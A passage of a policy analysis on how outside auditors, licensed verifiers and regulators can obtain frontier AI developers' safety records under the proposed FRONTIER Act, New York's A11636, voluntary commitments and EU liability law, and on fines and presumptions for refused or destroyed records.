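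The text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires large developers to hire a compliance auditor every year (section 4(c)). The very largest must also retain an "independent verification organization", a private firm with a federal licence (section 5). Section 5(e) sets out that firm's access rights.

| | Compliance auditor, section 4(c) | Licensed verifier, section 5(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's size, over three years | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
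| Main question | Has the developer followed its own safety framework? | Do the framework and the company's practices reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Reports | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Access | Records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The same, "upon request", for assessment and continuous monitoring |
| Security conditions | The developer may restrict notes and copying, or require on-premises review | Conditions must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" |
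| Limits on access | No express duty to report them | The verifier must report any material limit |

The verifier has the stronger position, mainly because of the last two rows. A developer could make a compliance auditor read 40,000 transcripts in a locked room without taking notes, and the bill would not require the developer to show that the restriction was needed. An auditor without notes would struggle to defend its findings, and nobody could check its work later. If the material is too sensitive to leave the building, the auditor's notes could stay there in a sealed file that the government may open.

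The rule for verifiers, by contrast, is too narrow. Section 4(c) lets developers impose security conditions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security and public safety, but Section 5(e) mentions only trade secrets and confidential business information. Read literally, Section 5(e) would let a developer restrict copying of a training recipe but not of working instructions for a pathogen. Congress could fix both sections by allowing all of these reasons in each and requiring every condition to be narrowly tailored.

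Under the bill, a verifier has to request a record, the record has to be reasonably necessary, and the developer has to respond in a "timely" way. A summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's cosponsors, describes the right more broadly, saying that verifiers would have access to unredacted records "at any time", which sounds like standing access.

### Who decides what is reasonably necessary

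The bill does not say who decides whether a record is reasonably necessary. In the earlier example, a developer ran a biological-weapons test nine times and published a score of 20%, but not the 41% that an unreleased checkpoint scored in another run. A compliance auditor asks for the log of all nine runs. The developer replies that its safety policy covers only the released version, so the other runs are not necessary to check compliance. The auditor thinks it can't tell whether the policy covers those runs until it knows what they were.

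In practice the developer would decide first whether the run log is necessary, because it has the log. Refusing a necessary record would violate the bill, so the US Attorney General could sue for a penalty and an order to comply. But the compliance auditor has no express duty to tell anyone about the refusal. Its report must describe its methods and the kinds of information it reviewed, so a careful reader might notice that a run log was missing. The Attorney General would also normally have to prove the violation. That would bring back the circular demand to show that a record was necessary to the audit when nobody outside the company had read it.

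A licensed verifier is better placed than a compliance auditor when a developer refuses access. The verifier must describe the refusal in a report that goes to the government and the developer at the same time, and it may refer violations of section 5 to the Attorney General. The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license verifiers and could set minimum requirements for their assessments. The Under Secretary might use that power to specify which records verifiers must see. The bill gives the Under Secretary no equally clear power over compliance auditors' access.

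The licence also gives the verifier a reason to insist on access. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models the verifier approved are found to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, praises this accountability but also wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill shields verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

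The bill could let the auditor judge which records it needs, just as it leaves the timing of assessments to the verifier's "professional judgment", subject to a minimum frequency. The auditor would state which duty it was checking and why it needed the record, and the developer would have to produce the record unless it proved that the auditor did not need it. A developer might fear that an auditor paid by the hour would ask for everything, but it could take an excessive request to the Under Secretary, who under the bill would already have 30 days to rule on disputes over redactions in verifiers' reports.

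### What the government and the public would see

The bill has conflicting requirements for the compliance auditor's report. Section 4(c) requires the developer to send a redacted copy to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General, and to give them access to one on request, which adds very little. But section 4(f) requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under section 4 to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. The most natural reading is that the Under Secretary gets the whole report but the Attorney General, who would bring any federal lawsuit, does not.

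The bill is clearer about the verifier's report. The Under Secretary receives it directly, and both officials can ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials. The bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to subpoena a developer, so the verifier's file might be the Under Secretary's best way to get a run log, provided the verifier had asked for the log.

The public would get a summary and a redacted copy of both reports. The developer must describe and justify what it removed from each, but only section 5 limits redactions to what is "reasonably necessary" to protect secrets, safety, security or privacy. It is also the only section with a procedure for challenging them. If an official thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary can read the original privately and rule on the redaction. The bill doesn't specify who has to persuade the Under Secretary. It should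 put that burden on the developer, which knows what harm disclosing each passage could do.

### New York's bill and Anthropic's draft

Bill A11636, introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) on July 29, would add a yearly outside review to the state's RAISE Act. It uses the same phrase, "reasonably necessary", but would require the state's AI office to set the level of access by regulation before July 2028. The office could therefore decide in advance that every verifier gets the complete run log. With a general rule, verifiers wouldn't each have to argue with their own clients over access, though the office would need to keep the rule current and the bill requires a review every year.

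New York's verifier would also have a broader task, checking whether the developer had followed its framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its statements about catastrophic risk were consistent with the verifier's findings. The published score of 20% in the example is such a statement, so the developer could no longer withhold the other eight runs by arguing that its policy didn't cover them. The verifier would need those runs to judge whether the score was misleading.

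The verifier would publish its own summary, leaving out anything that would endanger trade secrets or security. The office and the state's Attorney General could inspect the full report. This gives the developer less control over publication than the FRONTIER Act does. But A11636 grants access only to "materials", while the federal bill also mentions staff and systems. A verifier might read a release memo but have no right to question the manager who wrote it. The New York bill also does not expressly require reports to disclose limits on access, although the office could add that requirement when it sets the minimum contents of a report.

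Developers could choose their own verifiers until 2029, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, they would have to choose from firms the office had accredited. The office could also bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at frontier developers for a time after they leave. This would protect the verifier's independence and help keep the developer's secrets from its rivals.

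The FRONTIER Act would probably block A11636. It bars states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, expressly including any duty to give auditors access to models, training data, source code or evaluation results. The provision also targets the Illinois law, which has the only yearly audit requirement enacted so far. The bill preserves state laws that apply to businesses generally, so attorneys general would probably keep their ordinary subpoena powers. But the states would lose their own audit rules, and the federal rule for compliance auditors is weaker than New York's would be.

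Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web, evaluators under the bill would not need a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. Without a licence requirement, new evaluators could start work more easily, which matters while few firms can do the work. But the government would lose a simple way to remove an evaluator that accepted too little access.

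### Auditors under the White House accord

Six companies may have auditors well before any of these bills becomes law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord is a set of voluntary commitments and that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

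The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. None of the dated commitments covers which records the auditors may see.

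A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract for a few tests of its released model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the accord's promise to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". An evaluator may never need to read a release memo. NPR also reports that, without uniform rules, outside evaluators face an unequal power relationship with the companies and possible conflicts of interest.

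These audits could be more useful if the auditor reported to the board committee instead of to the managers whose decisions it was reviewing. The auditor could then take a refused request to directors with authority over those managers. Each company could add this requirement to the auditor's contract without waiting for Congress.

### Embedded evaluators

Some developers have promised deeper access, in which outsiders work inside the company for long periods. On September 18, Anthropic announced such an arrangement with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's", follow models through training and talk directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

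An embedded evaluator has less need to guess which records exist. If Faculty's staff sat with the team running a biological-weapons test, they might learn of the 41% run the same afternoon, while a yearly auditor might never hear of it. This arrangement resembles a bank examiner's standing access, but it depends on a contract the developer can decline to renew.

Access "comparable to an employee's" needs a definition, though, because a salesperson and the head of safety testing can open very different files. The contract should name the jobs whose access the evaluators will match, and let the evaluators see an index of the files that people in those jobs cannot open. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find.

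Payment is another concern. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be independent, with no other significant business with frontier developers and no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture also helps companies and governments adopt AI, so whether it meets the first condition depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic's products.

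Critics may doubt an auditor's independence even when the developer does not pay for the audit. Anthropic was also talking to METR about doing some embedded evaluation with METR's own money. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt METR's independence because it has links to Anthropic employees and investors. METR replies that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. Using several evaluators would reduce reliance on any one of them. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the Accenture deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic plans to add other evaluators.

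### Who controls what auditors publish

Evaluators with more access learn more secrets, which gives developers more reason to control what evaluators publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. One of them said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by October 8.

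Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

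According to Reuters, the developers fear that embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals, and the parties have discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The worry is legitimate, and the restriction seems reasonable if there are enough qualified evaluators. Another proposal, to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work, would do more damage. An engineer might not admit to an evaluator that the developer had released a model despite a bad test result if a colleague were taking notes.

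Anthropic's reason for approving new firms' reports is weaker. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a model, but the developer can correct errors by commenting on a draft. A right of approval also lets the developer block accurate criticism, and new firms are in the weakest position to object. Redaction is a narrower power, but Reuters' sources said information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. A developer might treat the number of attempts per task as a secret of its testing method, even though that number explains why one run scored 41% and another 20%.

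### Terms for a law or contract

A legislature could require the following terms, and a developer could accept most of them by contract:

The audit agreement should require the developer to give the auditor, without being asked, an index of all dangerous-capability tests, internal models and release decisions for the period. The auditor may request any other record, system or interview by naming the commitment it is checking and explaining how the request would help. Within five working days, the developer must comply, offer a substitute or object in writing, and it must prove that the request is unnecessary or that the substitute is adequate. A neutral expert, whom both sides approved before the audit began, must decide any dispute within ten working days. The auditor's report must list every request that the developer refused, delayed or met with a substitute, and every conclusion this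 weakened. The developer may respond to the list but not edit it. The auditor must send the full report to the regulator and the developer on the same day. The developer may redact the public version only to prevent a specific harm, and the auditor must state whether the redactions hide anything important to its conclusions. If the developer replaces the auditor, both must explain why to the regulator.

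The first term covers records the auditor would not know to request. The fifth builds on the FRONTIER Act's rule for verifiers by connecting each refusal to the conclusions it affects. A reader learns more from "we could not determine whether the developer reported every test above its danger threshold" than from "the developer withheld 12 documents." The regulator can then request the withheld records itself.

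The last term addresses a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which forbids paying an auditor according to its findings but doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable firm the following year. Some changes of auditor have ordinary explanations, such as price or a lack of expertise. A regulator that hears from both sides can compare their accounts and look more closely if the change came soon after a disputed request.

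## When records are refused, delayed or destroyed

A developer that loses a dispute over access can still withhold the records. If handing them over would harm it more than refusing, it has good reason to refuse, and it hardly matters who had to justify the request. A law that assigns the burden of justification therefore also has to set a consequence for failing to hand over records.

Courts and legislatures have four main tools. Contempt and fines penalize refusal. An adverse inference or a presumption lets the decision-maker settle the disputed fact without the record, so either can still work after the developer has deleted the record.

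### Court orders and contempt

The developer in the earlier example published a 20% score on a biological-weapons test and left out a run that scored 41%. Suppose a court orders it to produce the log of all nine runs and it doesn't. To have the developer held in civil contempt, the requester generally has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it disobeyed a clear order. The court can then fine the developer until it complies.

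Such fines can grow quickly. In 2023, Twitter delayed giving federal prosecutors data from Donald Trump's account because it objected to an order that barred it from telling him about the warrant. A judge set a fine of $50,000 for the first day and doubled it each day. Twitter complied on the third day and owed $350,000, which the D.C. Circuit upheld. The fine for the tenth day alone would have been $25.6 million. A judge who uses a doubling fine doesn't need to know what a company gains by holding out, because the fine soon exceeds any plausible gain.

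But an agency with a subpoena must win an enforcement order before it can seek contempt, and contempt can't bring back a record that no longer exists. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), a court had ordered a company president to give the tax authority his firms' books. At the contempt hearing, he said he didn't have them, then refused to answer questions about it. The Supreme Court held that someone who claims to be unable to comply must produce evidence of it, and that invoking the right to silence doesn't replace that evidence. A developer that doesn't have a requested log should therefore say so, with evidence, before the court orders it to produce one.

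If a party to a lawsuit disobeys an order to produce records, Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also lets the judge treat a disputed fact as proved. In *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982), a mining company needed foreign insurers' records to show that the insurers had enough contact with Pennsylvania to be sued there. The insurers repeatedly failed to produce the records, so the judge treated the contact as established, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. This answers the circular demand, because a court can decide a point against a party that withholds the only evidence on it.

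### Why deletion can be safer than refusal

A different rule, Rule 37(e), covers lost electronic records. It applies only if a party should have kept the information for a lawsuit that had begun or that it anticipated, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may take the steps needed to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge may allow an adverse inference only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

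Some courts used to allow an adverse inference when a party had lost records through carelessness. The committee that wrote the current rule in 2015 rejected this because people also carelessly lose files that would have helped them. In the *Zubulake* litigation, Judge Scheindlin refused the inference in 2003 over missing backup tapes because Zubulake could not show that they would have supported her. She did make UBS pay for witnesses to be questioned again. The following year she found that UBS staff had wilfully deleted emails, and she granted the inference. The jury awarded Zubulake about $29 million.

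Intent is hard but not impossible to prove. In *Epic v. Google*, an antitrust case, Google had let employees decide whether to keep internal chats that otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. The judge found that Google had meant to keep the chats out of the lawsuit, and told the jury in 2023 that it could assume the lost chats were unfavourable to Google.

If the developer in the example deleted the 41% run in a routine clean-up before anyone expected a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) would not apply. OpenAI deleted the Books1 and Books2 datasets in 2022, before the book authors sued, so a request for an inference would depend partly on whether OpenAI anticipated litigation when it deleted them. A law requiring developers to keep logs would not necessarily settle this, because the committee treated duties under other laws as separate from the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

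Perversely, a developer can be better off deleting a log than refusing to produce it. If it disobeys an order to produce an existing log, it can lose the disputed point without any proof of what it was trying to hide. But if it deleted the log, it loses the point only if the requester proves intent, probably from the developer's own files. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors must also prove intent.

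US wage law has a better model. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), workers claimed pay for time that their employer had not properly recorded. The Supreme Court said that if an employer fails to keep the records the law requires, workers need only give enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of their hours. The employer must then produce precise figures or show that the estimate is unreasonable, even if nobody has proved that it meant to hide anything.

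### The EU's presumption of defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies a similar idea to defective products, including software. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. AI system providers count as manufacturers, even if they supply the software as a cloud service, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only what is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant fails to do so, Article 10 requires the court to presume, without proof of intent, that the product is defective, though the defendant may rebut this. The directive's reason, as quoted in the National Law Review, is that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and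 are better informed than the injured person".

If an AI agent wipes a family's photographs from a home computer, the family can show what they asked it to do and what it deleted, but not whether the developer had seen the fault in testing. If the developer withholds its test transcripts, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes that the defect caused the loss if deleted files are typical of that defect. The developer's best evidence to rebut these presumptions would usually be the transcripts it withheld.

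The presumption puts little pressure on a developer when the claim is small, however. A developer might prefer to pay for one family's photographs to keep a regulator from seeing the same transcripts. A defendant could also argue that a log it destroyed years ago is not "at its disposal", and national courts will have to decide whether that argument works.

Article 10 also helps claimants who get the records but can't make sense of them. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely. The presumption adds little where the ordinary standard is already "more likely than not". It matters much more in Germany, where a judge normally has to be close to certain. A claimant who convinces a German judge that a defect is 65% likely would ordinarily lose, but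 could win with the presumption.

### National versions in December 2026

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Twelve other countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on October 27. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

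If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, a claimant there generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, so an agent released in November stays under the old rules.

National laws also differ. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", according to Eversheds Sutherland, which makes the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and market authorities. If a third party refuses, the court may penalise it but does not presume a defect, which is fair to a defendant that may not control the third party. The German law also covers documents that a defendant must compile from existing information,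 so a developer with scattered test records could not simply reply that it has no list of its test runs.

Italy has gone further for AI. Under a decree in force since September 30, 2026, a claimant with a plausible case can ask for system logs, risk-management files and other technical documents. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* explains that if the other party withholds documentation specified under the AI Act without justification, the court may treat the claimant's alleged facts as admitted. For other evidence, the court may draw inferences from the refusal. A third party that refuses risks a penalty of €1,500 to €10,000, a small sum for a large company.

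### A presumption for regulators

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property or lost data. A regulator would need a separate rule, and the main choice in drafting it is what to presume.

If the developer withholds the log of its nine runs, a narrow rule would presume that an unreported run crossed the 30% danger threshold. A broad rule would presume that the developer had broken its duty to evaluate the model properly. The broad version, a presumption of non-compliance, makes sense where the law requires a developer to keep a record as proof that it did something, much as a taxpayer must keep receipts to claim a deduction. For other records, the regulator should still have to connect the presumed fact to a breach. A clause could read:

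> If a developer does not produce a record by the date in a final ruling, and does not show a reasonable excuse, the decision-maker must presume that the fact named in the regulator's request is true, provided that the record would probably have settled the question. The developer may rebut the presumption by proving that the fact is more likely false than true. If the law required the developer to keep the record as proof that it complied with a duty, the decision-maker must presume, on the same terms, that it did not comply.

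The clause shifts both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, so a few reassuring runs would not be enough to rebut the presumption.

### What a fine has to exceed

A presumption decides a case, but the regulator still doesn't learn how the model reached 41% or whether the next model will do the same. A regulator that needs the record itself has to make withholding it unprofitable.

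The pending federal FRONTIER Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. California's SB 53 has the same maximum but doesn't count each day separately. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer intentionally or negligently fails to answer a request.

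The table compares a developer at the bill's $5 billion threshold with a larger one. It assumes steady revenue, and that the withheld records protect a model whose profit equals 20% of the company's revenue:

| | $5 billion over 36 months | $30 billion over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day | $4.6 million | $27 million |
| FRONTIER Act fine as a share of revenue | 22% | 3.7% |
| Profit per day from the model | $0.9 million | $5.5 million |
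| AI Act maximum | $50 million | $300 million |
| Days until the US maximum exceeds the EU maximum | 50 | 300 |

The federal fine would barely deter the smaller developer even if the developer were certain it would have to pay. If it saw a 50% chance of escaping the fine, the expected fine would be $0.5 million a day, and withholding records would be profitable. For the larger developer, withholding would be profitable even if the fine were certain. Its revenue would cover SB 53's maximum fine in under an hour.

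The maximum EU fine is 3% of a developer's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it does not increase with the length of the delay. For a developer large enough for the 3% to apply, that is about 11 days' revenue. At a 20% profit margin, both developers in the table would earn it back in about 55 days. But a developer can't simply wait until it is too late for the Commission to impose a fine. Under the Commission's procedural regulation, the five-year limit restarts with each request for information, up to ten years in total, and pauses while the EU courts hear a challenge.

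These sums omit bad publicity, criminal liability and the chance that a regulator restricts the model. They also assume that producing the records would cost the company all of the model's profit, when it might only have to add a safeguard. In general, the fine must exceed the gain from withholding divided by the chance of having to pay. If hiding a run is worth $100 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion. Raising the chance of discovery to 50%, perhaps with a tamper-evident log, would lower that to $200 million.

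The bill's drafting creates further problems. It does not define a violation, so refusing to hand over the log of nine runs might cost a developer $1 million or $9 million a day. And in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the list of fines for the largest developers omits the duties to keep the materials behind a licensed verifier's report and to show them to federal officials. The Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce either duty, but an injunction can't restore deleted files. The omission may be a mistake, because the list includes a subsection that imposes no duty on developers.

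A daily fine can also penalize a developer for raising a reasonable objection. If the fine runs from the first refusal and a court takes 200 days to rule on the objection, the developer could owe $200 million if it loses. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a state can't set penalties so severe that companies are afraid to challenge a law in court. The fine should therefore start when a neutral decision-maker orders the developer to produce the records, or earlier if the developer objected in bad faith.

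### Emergency orders without the evidence

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaching the order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, could mean up to ten years in prison. But section 8 gives the Secretary no power to demand the records that would justify the order.

The Secretary can start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The order takes effect at once and lapses within 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must disclose all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. The Secretary can't repeat a lapsed provisional order unless the facts are materially different. No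 other federal official can restrict a frontier model on these grounds, because section 8 would be the exclusive means of doing so, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains.

It is reasonable to make the government justify shutting down a product. But if a verifier suspects that a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, and the developer withholds the transcripts that would confirm it, the Secretary has to justify the shutdown without them. The Secretary's own department would run the hearing, so the missing evidence may matter most later, when a court reviews whether the final order was arbitrary.

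The Under Secretary can seek the largest developers' records indirectly, by requiring a new assessment by a verifier and asking for the supporting materials. But the fine for refusing a verifier access is the same $1 million a day. If the larger developer in the table refused for 135 days, covering both orders, it would owe up to $135 million. By defeating the final order, it would keep about $493 million in profit from 90 days of sales. The smaller developer would keep only about $82 million, so it would lose money by refusing if the fine were certain.

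An adverse inference would only partly solve this. Suppose developers whose models pose an imminent risk are four times as likely to refuse as other developers:

| Chance of an imminent risk on the Secretary's other evidence | Chance after the refusal |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 63% |

If "adequate evidence" means more likely than not, the inference is enough to uphold the order only when the other evidence already puts the chance above 20%. If developers also refuse often for innocent reasons, so that the ratio is only 1.5, the other evidence has to put the chance above 40%. The inference therefore helps least when the developer has withheld nearly everything, because little other evidence is available.

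Drawing an inference from a refusal also requires a demand that was refused. In *UAW v. NLRB* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, which would hear appeals over emergency orders, held that a labour agency could draw an inference from an employer's refusal to obey a subpoena without first asking a court to enforce it. But the Secretary, unlike that agency, would have no subpoena to rely on.

Congress should therefore let the Secretary demand specified records when issuing a provisional order, and pause the 45-day clock while the developer fails to produce them. Delay would prolong the suspension, and nobody would have to guess what the records contain. To prevent the Secretary from keeping a model off the market with endless requests, a neutral official should confirm within days that each requested record is relevant to the alleged risk. An adverse inference could help when the developer has destroyed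 records.

EU law gives the Commission a stronger position. If a developer refuses a valid request for information, the Commission could arguably treat the refusal as the apparent infringement it needs for interim measures, but it would still need evidence of an urgent risk.

Section 8 could still change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without her Republican co-author. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build new ones, but not the Secretary's access to records.

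### Silence, honest loss and records that never existed

A company that must hand over documents may still be entitled to refuse some questions. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to supply facts and existing documents that help to prove an infringement, but not to give answers that would amount to admitting one. By the same reasoning, the AI Office could require a developer to say how many times it ran a test and to produce the log, but probably could not require it to explain why it had concealed the 41% result. A developer that declines to answer such a question should face neither a fine nor a presumption against it, because either would pressure it into making the admission that *Orkem* protects it from.

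US companies have less protection, because the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination does not cover them. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who holds company records must produce them even if the records incriminate that employee. Employees can still refuse to testify against themselves.

Records lost by accident need different treatment. Suppose one developer in ten is hiding something, and those developers lose the relevant log 20% of the time, while honest ones lose it 2% of the time. A developer whose log is missing then has a 53% chance of hiding something. That is enough to demand an explanation but a poor basis for punishment. The developer should have to show what it lost, when and how, and offer other sources, such as backups or records of which jobs ran on its chips. If the explanation is credible, a fitting remedy is to repeat the test that the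 log covered, at the developer's expense, provided the model checkpoint still exists.

A claim that a record never existed is harder still to judge, because a dishonest developer will say the same thing as an honest one. The decision-maker should accept a sworn account of a diligent search unless other evidence contradicts it, as the fact sheet describing bias tests did in the Workday case. It should not presume that a test nobody ran would have produced a bad score. If the law required the test, the penalty should be for failing to run it.

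If this penalty is too small, a developer that expects a bad result will skip the test and pay. A legislature could instead require any untested model to have the same safeguards as a model above the danger threshold. The developer could remove the safeguards by running the test and scoring below the threshold, and no one would have to decide whether it had skipped the test out of carelessness or to hide something.
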